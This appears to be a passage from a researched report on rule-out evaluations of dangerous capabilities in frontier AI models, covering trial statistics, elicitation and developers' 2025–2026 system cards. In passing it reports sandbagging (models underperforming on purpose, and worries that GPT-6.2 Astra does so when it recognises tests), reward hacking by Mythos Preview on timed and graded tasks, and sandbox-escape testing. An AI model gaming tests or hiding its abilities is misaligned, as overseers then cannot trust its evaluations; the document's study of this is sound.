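| Opus 4.6 | 190× | Just under 8 hours |
| Opus 4.7 | 372× | More than 40 hours |
| Mythos Preview | 399× | More than 40 hours |
| Mythos 5 | 431× | More than 40 hours |
| Opus 5 | 449× | More than 40 hours |

The open-ended score does help, because it separates the four strongest models in the table, which a pass mark of 100 or even 300 would not do. But it is a rough guide. Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, although Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 the better model in almost all cases. Opus 5 set a record, but Anthropic judged its abilities in AI research to be comparable to those of Mythos 5. The result expressed in hours of human work is the same for all four of the strongest models.

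METR also measures ability in human working time and has reached a similar limit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks, most of which human experts have completed while being timed. For each AI model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time an expert needs, and reports the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. To estimate that length accurately, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An estimate above 16 hours is therefore reasonable evidence that a model has passed that level, but poor evidence of how far past it the model is.

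Even a conversion with no upper limit would not show how far a model is from the capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold is about replacing a researcher, which Anthropic stresses takes much more than doing most of a researcher's short tasks. A model could do months' worth of kernel optimisation and still be bad at choosing what to work on, or at keeping a vague project going for a week. After the 427 result, Anthropic wrote that "the margin to the threshold is unclear".

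Anthropic has the same difficulty with a biology test on which its models still score well below the maximum. The biosecurity group SecureBio wrote the questions, which cover unusual biological knowledge and serve as a weak proxy for the ability to develop novel weapons. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% on the test and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Anthropic expects a model that does badly on the test to be unable to help with such weapons, but it doesn't know what score would be high enough to worry about. It therefore can't tell whether the 8-point increase moved the newer model towards the threshold or further beyond it.

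By April 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting most of its research tasks with capped scores, because the scores no longer distinguished recent models from one another. It kept the open-ended tasks to compare models, but did not use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had reached the threshold. In September, Anthropic did not run these tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1.

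## How far can a low score be trusted?

A rule-out evaluation is useful only if a low score is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Much of the literature on AI evaluations, however, holds that a test can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. *Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, calls this a fundamental asymmetry, because success in a test shows that a model can do something, while failure could mean either that the model has reached a real limit or that the testers have failed to bring out what it can do.

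### Presence and absence

The two views are compatible, because a test measures whether a model can do a task, while developers want to know whether it can help cause a harm. If the harm requires the task, a model that truly can't do the task can't help cause the harm, though a model that can do it may still be unable to help. But failing the test doesn't prove that a model can't do the task, since it might have succeeded with more time or a better prompt.

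| Result | Can the model do the task? | Can it help to cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Unclear, because the harm takes other abilities too |
| Failure | Probably not, if the testers drew out its best performance | Probably not, if they did and the harm requires the task |

The textbook is right about the task, and designers of rule-out evaluations are also right about the harm, as long as the model did its best and the task is necessary for causing that harm.

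Even the "yes" in the table depends on an assumption. Imagine a program that consists of a look-up table, with every question in a biology test listed beside the correct answer. It gets full marks and can't answer anything else. Now imagine a program with an expert's knowledge of biology that recognises the test questions and hands them to a much weaker program to answer. It scores badly, yet it could help an attacker with any question the testers didn't ask. Hardly anyone thinks that today's models work in either of these ways, but the test scores can't be the reason, because the scores would be the same if they did. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how developers train models. (Real models can underperform on purpose, and *Limitations* describes experiments in which several did so at arithmetic after learning that high scores would lead to the removal of the ability.)

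### Did the model do its best?

Barnett and Thiergart's main argument against trusting low scores is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and that the shortfall can be huge. They cite a twentyfold improvement by Glazunov and Brand. GPT-4 Turbo had at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

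With models newer than those of 2024, a low score may mean only that the testers stopped too early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this with the security company Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models could use up to 50 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the rule-out line were 20%, a tester who used 2 million tokens would report that the capability was absent.

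A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million.

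The error from testing with too few tokens tends to grow with each generation, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A low score on written biology questions may therefore depend less on the budget than a low score on hacking tasks does.

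Testers can look for this problem by raising the budget until the score stops rising. That has been difficult so far in hacking, where *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and observed no plateau. Even a score that levels off isn't conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time limit, a cap on steps or poor handling of long histories can each produce a false plateau.

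To assess the risk of people misusing a model, testers need to get at least as much out of it as an attacker could, but they don't need to find its true maximum. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, because testers can use a version of the model without safety training and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular kind of task. With those advantages, testers can probably outdo an amateur, but they may not outdo a state. They lose the advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. When the risk is a model acting on its own, there is no attacker to match, so testers would have to get close to the model's true limit.

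### What the test leaves out

A low score describes what a model could do with the tools it had on the day of the test. Better scaffolds may come later, like the experimental one that more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's speedup in kernel optimisation. Users can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. *Limitations* describes how Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with about 100 speakers. Gemini could then translate a sentence from Kalamang into English, although its training data almost certainly contained no Kalamang. A test without the books would have given a low score and underestimated what someone could do with Gemini and the books.

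Developers also make specialised versions of their models. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies should train and test versions that specialise in a dangerous ability, such as designing new bioweapons, to find out how capable someone could make the model in that area. When the article was written, only OpenAI had committed to this, and the author found limited evidence that it had kept that commitment.

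AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. But Sol's failures don't show that a specialised version would fail. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one such model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as built on Sol and trained to find unknown vulnerabilities and develop chains of exploits. It also refuses fewer risky requests. Sol's failures didn't predict how the next generation would do either, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

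Even if the model did its best, the inference from a low score fails if an attacker can cause the harm without doing the tested task. Zero Energy shows how easily designers could overlook a route. AISI deliberately planted no way into the network, but the two Astra models found attack paths anyway. If a test had covered only the routes its designers had in mind, a model could have failed every task and still broken in.

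Which tasks are necessary also depends on who the attacker is. Commenting on Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, one reader pointed out that people with both radical beliefs and science degrees aren't hard to find. A model that is bad at teaching laboratory basics could still help such a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a debate about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes experts more efficient. It also notes that chemical and biological evaluations usually test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. It concludes that it is unclear whether the evaluations understate or overstate the risk.

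### What a run of failures can show

Even if the task is necessary and the elicitation is excellent, a model that succeeds occasionally may fail on every attempt in a short test. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, chance of failing 59 times in a row. So after 59 straight failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%.

More generally, if a model fails all n independent trials, the upper bound p on its success rate is the solution of

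(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, their point was that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero. Other medical researchers went on to recommend that doctors report an upper bound even for complications that have not yet occurred.

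Long AI evaluations rarely include that many trials. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten runs at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each, and the model never finished. Ten failures leave an upper bound of 26% on its success rate, so it might still succeed one time in four. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. If the two models were equally good and had three successes in their 20 runs, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The number of steps completed is more informative than success or failure. Of the 32 steps in the attack, Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

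How low the upper bound needs to be depends partly on how many times an attacker can try. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In the tests with Irregular, an AISI run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. For hacking, where failed attempts may cost little and success is usually obvious, ruling out a success rate of 5% may not be very reassuring. It is more reassuring for a weapons project in which each attempt takes months and uses scarce materials.

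*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, turns this reasoning into a formal procedure. The tester chooses a safety threshold p₀ for the model's success rate and starts by assuming that the true rate is at least that high. The tester may conclude that the rate is lower only if a model with a success rate of p₀ would be very unlikely to succeed as few times as the tested model did. The model can succeed occasionally and still meet this standard, but each success increases the number of trials needed. Ruling out a success rate of 5% or more takes 59 trials if the model never succeeds and 93 if it succeeds once.

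They applied the method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The power of a test is its chance of reaching a conclusion when it is true. A model with a real success rate of 1%, safely below a 5% threshold, has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials. If it does, a tester who stops there can't rule out a rate of 5%. With 20 trials the tester can't rule it out either, because even 20 failures leave an upper bound of 14%.

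To reduce the number of trials, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the aim is to tell a success rate of 5% from one of 1%, with about a 5% chance of error in either direction. A test of fixed size needs 181 trials. In the sequential version, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides them by 5. The tester stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way. This takes 72 trials if the model fails every one, and about 110 on average if its true success rate is 1%. That average is roughly 40% lower than the fixed test's 181, in line with the paper's figure of up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

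The paper also corrects for testing many capabilities at once, since each additional test is another chance to wrongly declare a capability absent. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test gets an error rate of 0.5%, and ruling out a 5% success rate takes 104 failures in a row.

All these figures assume independent trials. Benchmarks often contain groups of similar questions, and a model that fails one question in a group will probably fail the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 failures count as about 157 independent ones, so the upper bound is 1.9% instead of 1%. Kaur counts a hundred probes from an expert as only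 one trial if the expert adapts each probe to the last reply. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a similar objection, that the case's tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. The case claimed that a model was incapable of scheming against its overseers.

More trials also can't make up for weak elicitation. If a model fails 299 times with 2 million tokens, the tester has good evidence about what it does with that budget but very little about what it would do with 50 million. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how the testers elicited them is only a claim about a testing configuration. Kaur proposes using a positive control, a reference model that definitely has the ability. If the procedure brings out the ability in nine of ten attempts on that model, a failure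 on the new model is some evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

### If the test misses one dangerous model in five

In the worked example, a dangerous model scored below the rule-out line only 2% of the time, so a low score cut the chance of danger from 20% to 0.8%. The 2% was made up, and the true figure could easily be higher. If testers have a 10% chance of failing to elicit the ability, and there is a separate 10% chance that an attacker could cause the harm without the tested task, they will miss about 19% of dangerous models.

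Suppose 20% of dangerous models score low. The likelihood ratio of a low score is then 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or 1/3, instead of 1/30. Of 1,000 models, 520 score low and 40 of those are dangerous, so a model that scores low has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous. The low score still reduces the estimated chance of danger, but that chance is nearly ten times the earlier figure and too high to justify releasing a model without safeguards if the harm would be catastrophic.

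The table shows other miss rates. As before, the chance of danger is 20% before the test and 60% of harmless models score low.

| Dangerous models that score low | Chance of danger after a low score | Evidence from a low score | Evidence from a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 4.9 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.6 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.6 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 20% | 7.7% | 1.6 bits | 1.0 bits |
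| 40% | 14% | 0.6 bits | 0.6 bits |

As an evaluation's miss rate rises, low scores weaken as evidence much faster than high scores do. At a miss rate of 2%, a low score provides almost four times as much evidence as a high score, but at 40% both provide the same small amount.

The miss rate also depends on how low the score is. *Safety Cases* cites GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For stronger models, it asks developers to show a large margin of safety, because someone may later find a way to improve the model's performance. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* likewise advises less confidence in the argument as results approach the level at which a model would need stronger protections. AISI's hacking example gives a rough idea of how much a margin helps. The score rose from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50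 million, or about 5 percentage points for each doubling of the budget. If that pace continues, a model that scores 45% needs less than twice as many tokens to reach a rule-out line of 50%, while a model that scores 5% needs more than 300 times as many.

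## What happened when frontier models crossed their rule-out lines?

By April 2026, Anthropic's models had crossed nearly all the rule-out lines the company had published for AI research and most of those for biology. The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models are the fullest record of this, because they usually give a test's line beside the score.

### The first crossings, in 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with its o3 model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported. OpenAI described the first as "reaching saturation", and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them at OpenAI's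 High capability threshold.

Stein-Perlman thinks these scores suggest that o3 had dangerous abilities, and that they certainly don't rule them out. It's true that the scores don't rule them out, but the claim that they suggest such abilities is weaker, because a model can beat experts on written questions and still be of little use to a novice. OpenAI may have been correct about o3, but the four scores can't have been the reason for its conclusion, and it didn't explain what was.

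Google DeepMind's results were even harder to interpret. The company concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical abilities, and shared the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests. But it gave no human scores for comparison and no rule-out lines, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had crossed any. Stein-Perlman also describes a test of AI research on which Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow for several attempts. Whether a model crosses a line can therefore depend heavily on how the developer counts attempts.

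Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not shown that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic was less consistent about LAB-Bench, the set of biology research questions on which o1-preview had done well. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said it no longer considered LAB-Bench a valid rule-out evaluation. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic then reported that the Claude 4 models were below the line, without mentioning its earlier statement. In November 2025 Anthropic reported LAB-Bench again, for Claude Opus 4.5. The model beat the human score on three of the four parts, with 91% on the questions about laboratory instructions, but scored below it on interpreting figures.

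Opus 4.5 hadn't technically crossed Anthropic's line, which required human-level scores on all four parts. That doesn't seem reassuring, because a model probably doesn't need to interpret figures well to help someone make a weapon. The user could look at the figures instead.

With ASL-3 safeguards in place, Anthropic turned to the next two thresholds. AI R&D-4 is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, and CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 had reached neither, but wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It was somewhat reassured that the model had only just reached its rule-out lines for AI research.

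### Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic tested it on two suites of AI research tasks. In the first, a model has to write or improve machine-learning code. Besides the kernel task, there are five:

- forecasting a time series
- writing a scaffold that helps a weaker model play a text-based game
- speeding up the training of a small language model
- training a simulated four-legged robot to move
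- writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language

The second suite consists of scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's own researchers have worked on.

The table gives results from the system cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. The last row is a separate software test.

| Test | Line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
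| Text-based game, best score | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 | Not reported |
| Language-model training, speedup | 4× | 16.5× | 34× | 52× |
| Four-legged robot, best score | 12 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Compiler, complex tests | 90% | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Second research suite | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |
| Hard SWE-bench problems solved, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.24 | Not reported |

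Opus 4.6 crossed most of the lines in the first suite. Anthropic's summary mentions the time-series task as the only exception, but the detailed results show that the model also missed the line on the compiler's complex tests. It passed 98% of the basic tests.

The lines that Opus 4.6 crossed represent much less work than the ones it missed. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 4 hours to reach the line on the robot task, 4 to 8 hours on language-model training and 8 hours on the text-based game. The hard time-series and compiler lines, which Opus 4.6 missed, each represent about 40 hours. This fits Anthropic's view that its models are much weaker at a researcher's longer projects. The kernel task is a partial exception, because Opus 4.6 passed the 40-hour mark there with the experimental scaffold. Anthropic took the higher score as a sign that the tools around the model had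 limited the score more than the model itself had.

Most of these figures are the best of many attempts (Anthropic ran 30 for each test). That makes sense for a rule-out evaluation, since one success shows that a model can do the task, but it hides some of the progress between models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same best score in the text-based game, 0.975, but Opus 4.5's average score was below the rule-out line and Opus 4.6's was well above it.

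The second suite supports a clearer rule-out argument. Anthropic reasons that a model that could not do most of these tasks would not meet its expectations for an entry-level researcher, so a low score would be strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. It set the line at 0.6, which it considered conservative, and said any higher score would need closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612.

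These narrow crossings show how artificial a sharp line can be. Anthropic calls the boundary between weak and strong performance on this suite subjective, and scores of 0.59 and 0.61 should lead to similar conclusions about a model. By February, however, two models in a row had scored above the line, so Anthropic could no longer point to a low score.

Oddly, Opus 4.6 crossed most of the lines for replacing a researcher but missed the SWE-bench line, which belongs to an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs from software projects, and Anthropic uses the 45 that would take an engineer more than an hour to fix. A model reaches the line if it solves more than half of them on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, just under the threshold of 22.5.

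Anthropic didn't argue that the SWE-bench score rules out the higher threshold, though at face value it would, because a model that can't reliably do a day's programming can't replace a researcher. There are good reasons not to make that argument.

The tests count success differently. The SWE-bench score averages over attempts, while most scores in the first research suite are from a model's best attempt. A model that succeeds one time in ten would cross a line based on its best attempt, but would score only 10% on a test that averages. The margin is also very small. If we treat the 45 problems as a sample from many similar ones, a score of 47% has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so another set of 45 could easily have put Opus 4.6 over the line. In any case, Anthropic had already met the checkpoint's security requirements.

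Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research, which "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the AI R&D-4 threshold. It reported results from the first suite for completeness and said it was discontinuing that suite. It still judged the model to be below the threshold, mainly because of a staff survey, but called the case for this "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also saw a high probability that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

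Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had reached AI R&D-4. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), agreed that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next model.

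### Claude Opus 4.6 in biology

In biology, Opus 4.6 met or crossed the rule-out line on every ASL-3 test except one. In that test, a model has to design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Claude models could meet either requirement, but not reliably both.

On SecureBio's virology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, more than twice the human experts' average of 22.1%. Earlier models had already crossed that line, including Opus 4.5 at 47.7% and Opus 4.1 at 42.9%. Anthropic therefore learned very little from Opus 4.6's score for the ASL-3 threshold.

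For CBRN-4, the state-programme threshold, Anthropic built six short computational biology tasks with help from the company Faculty. In these tasks, a model uses specialist software to analyse and design material related to pathogens. Each task had a lower line, for ruling the ability out, and an upper one. Opus 4.5 crossed the same three lower lines that earlier models had crossed. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to cross all six lower lines.

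Opus 4.6 also beat the expert score on BioMysteryBench, a test of general computational biology that doesn't directly involve weapons. When Anthropic ran a similar test on Opus 4.5, it explained that Claude would be unlikely to give much help to a state programme if it couldn't speed up experts in basic biology. Opus 4.5 had already scored 73% on the questions that human experts also tried, compared with 62% for the experts.

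Anthropic wrote that its automated biology benchmarks for CBRN-4 were largely saturated. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached CBRN-4, relying mainly on trials with human participants and on experts probing the model. But it said the rule-out was less clear than it would like.

Opus 4.6 crossed the lines on all six computational tasks, but in April Anthropic stopped using these tasks because of concerns about how it had specified and scored them. It said they had played only a very limited part in its earlier assessments. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the six lines Opus 4.6 would have crossed with sound scoring.

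### Cybench and the other hacking tests

Anthropic's policy had no formal capability threshold for hacking, so its hacking tests had no agreed level of danger to rule out. Anthropic still described some of them, the challenges in exploiting insecure software, as effective rule-out evaluations, reasoning that a model without those skills would be unlikely to run an attack alone or to help experts much. Opus 4.6 solved 5 of the 7 challenges that Anthropic reported.

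Cybench, the best-known of the hacking tests, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four public competitions. Anthropic ran 37 of them on Opus 4.6. The average success rate for a single attempt was 93%, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved them all at least once. Two months later, Mythos Preview was given 10 attempts at each of 35 challenges and succeeded every time. Anthropic then said that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

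It also found that its grader had marked some correct solutions as wrong. Such errors matter little when models solve half the challenges, but when models solve nearly all of them, most of the remaining failures may be grading errors.

In February Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current hacking evaluations. It cited the Cybench result and a score of 66% on CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software from a brief description. The Cybench result supports the claim, but the CyberGym score doesn't, because it left plenty of room for a stronger model to do better. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym in April.

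Anthropic seems to use "saturated" loosely. Opus 4.5 solved 21 problems on the hard SWE-bench set, fewer than half, and Anthropic described this result as "just below the threshold for saturation". In such cases the word means only that a model has crossed, or nearly crossed, a rule-out line. This matters when a developer decides which tests to stop running.

### Is it right to drop saturated tests?

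The Opus 4.6 system card omits biology tests that saturated during the testing of Opus 4.5, on the grounds that they serve as neither rule-out nor rule-in evaluations. It doesn't name them, but LAB-Bench and a set of questions about bioweapons are in the Opus 4.5 card's list of ASL-3 tests and not in the Opus 4.6 card's.

Developers have good reason to drop saturated rule-out tests. Another high score on one is almost no evidence of danger, and developers have better uses for their time before a release. Readers may also mistake a string of predictable scores near 100% for new reasons for alarm.

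But a low score on a saturated test would still be surprising. Suppose several models in a row score above 95% and their stronger successor scores 70%. A fault in the test's software, poor elicitation by the developer, or deliberate underperformance by the model would be a more likely explanation than a loss of ability. Any of these would cast doubt on the other results too, including the low scores that the developer is relying on. Anthropic, for example, had to rerun its research tests on Opus 4.6 after finding a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million. The new scores didn't change its conclusions. Running an old test that every recent model passes is an easy way to check for problems of this kind.

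Leaving out crossed tests also makes a report look more reassuring than the full record. Suppose a developer starts with 20 tests, its models cross the line on 15, and it stops reporting 12 of those. Its next report would show the model below the line on five of eight tests (63%), compared with five of the original 20 (25%).

The case for dropping a test is weaker still if models have crossed its rule-out line but not saturated it. Scores of 48% on virology questions or 0.612 on research tasks are far below the maximum.

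Anthropic was therefore right to stop treating these tests as rule-out evidence, but it shouldn't have dropped them from the report without naming them. A short list of each retired test's name, rule-out line, last score and reason for retirement would be enough. Anthropic came close to this with the open-ended research tasks that it kept reporting in April.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said its system cards would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", and it now compared many of its biology scores with "benchmarks of notable capability". Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long-form virology tasks, above the benchmark of 0.80, which was the same as the old rule-in line.

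Even then, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. It applied strong safeguards against that risk anyway, which made the answer less important.

Anthropic had also replaced its threshold for AI research, which had been the ability to automate the work of one entry-level researcher. A model would now have to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. The old tests can still rule a model out, since one that can't do a junior researcher's tasks can't replace the whole staff. But passing them is now even further from showing that a model meets the threshold.

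Mythos Preview scored 0.65 on the second research suite and crossed the hard time-series line that Opus 4.6 had missed. The compiler was the only research task where it still fell short, with 77% against a line of 90%. Anthropic said it expected a model at this level to saturate the suite.

Some of the model's high scores came from cheating in ways that Anthropic hadn't seen before on these tasks. In the language-model training task, it moved the real work into a part of the program that wasn't timed, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. In the forecasting task, it found the grading data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the attempts it flagged as invalid and checked the best remaining ones by hand. With Opus 4.5, it had already dropped two restricted versions of the kernel task because models often broke the restrictions and got falsely high scores. Developers can ignore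 this kind of cheating when scores are low enough to rule an ability out, but they need to check a high score before treating it as evidence of the ability.

In biology, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 at evading DNA screening, so that line remained uncrossed. Mythos Preview also did not cross the line in a trial where biologists used it to help write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders check each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the line was 1.8.

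That line had changed since Anthropic tested Opus 4.5, when it treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of growing ability. Anthropic called that threshold conservative and said it might revise it. In the card for Opus 4.6, after consulting experts, it lowered the line to 1.8. The new figure is easier to defend as a sign of real danger, because a protocol with four fatal mistakes doesn't work. But the original line was the better early warning, and Mythos Preview would have crossed it.

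Anthropic retired other tests for reasons besides saturation. It dropped SecureBio's creative biology questions because it now had experts probe the model directly.

On one of the new tests, Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, had crossed a rule-out line from the start. Dyno Therapeutics supplied the task, in which a model uses a small set of measurements to predict how well other RNA sequences work and to design better ones. Since 2018, Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology. Anthropic set one line at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the best human score. On both prediction and design, Mythos Preview's average score was above the lower line but below the upper one. Anthropic describes success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences, so the lower line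 is a rule-out line.

Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack on a company network, but outside testers reported that it failed to complete a simulated attack on the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. It also failed to find a new way out of a properly configured and up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. These failures are useful rule-out evidence, but the model's performance was still improving when it reached the testers' token limit.

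### From July to November 2026

Anthropic could rule out even less with its next models. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, it argued largely that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already in general use and which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This argument doesn't require a rule-out line, but it depends on the earlier judgement being right, and it can't be used for a model that is more capable than all earlier ones.

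New hacking tests had by then replaced Cybench. Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Claude Opus 5*, reports that on two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six, so the tests could still separate the two models given enough time. In September, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that its new model had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

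In its reports from this period, OpenAI judges which capability level each model has reached. It uses two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of risk. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as High in hacking and in biology and chemistry. None of them reached High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI's category for AI that speeds up AI research.

GPT-6 Astra went further and reached the Critical level in hacking, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had at first thought only that the model might be at that level, and it gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations before announcing that it was. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

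Further tests settled the question that the first results had left open, which is how developers would like the zone between a rule-out line and a rule-in line to work. This was probably easier in hacking than it would be in biology, because testers can let a model attack a realistic copy of a network but can't let it help an amateur make a virus.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's verdict that both are Critical in hacking and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also rated Astra, but not Sol, High in self-improvement. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to the public.

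| OpenAI model | Hacking | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 family (July) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical | High | High |

The Critical level in biology is one of the few thresholds that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has not reached, so low scores on the tests for that level can still help rule it out. Mowshowitz reports that the model did slightly better overall than its predecessor on those tests and slightly worse on the tests for the High level. A small drop on tests that earlier models already did well on would normally mean little, but Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz worries that it may be underperforming on purpose. He doubts that it has reached Critical in biology,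 but isn't confident that it hasn't.

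## What do developers rely on once a test no longer rules anything out?

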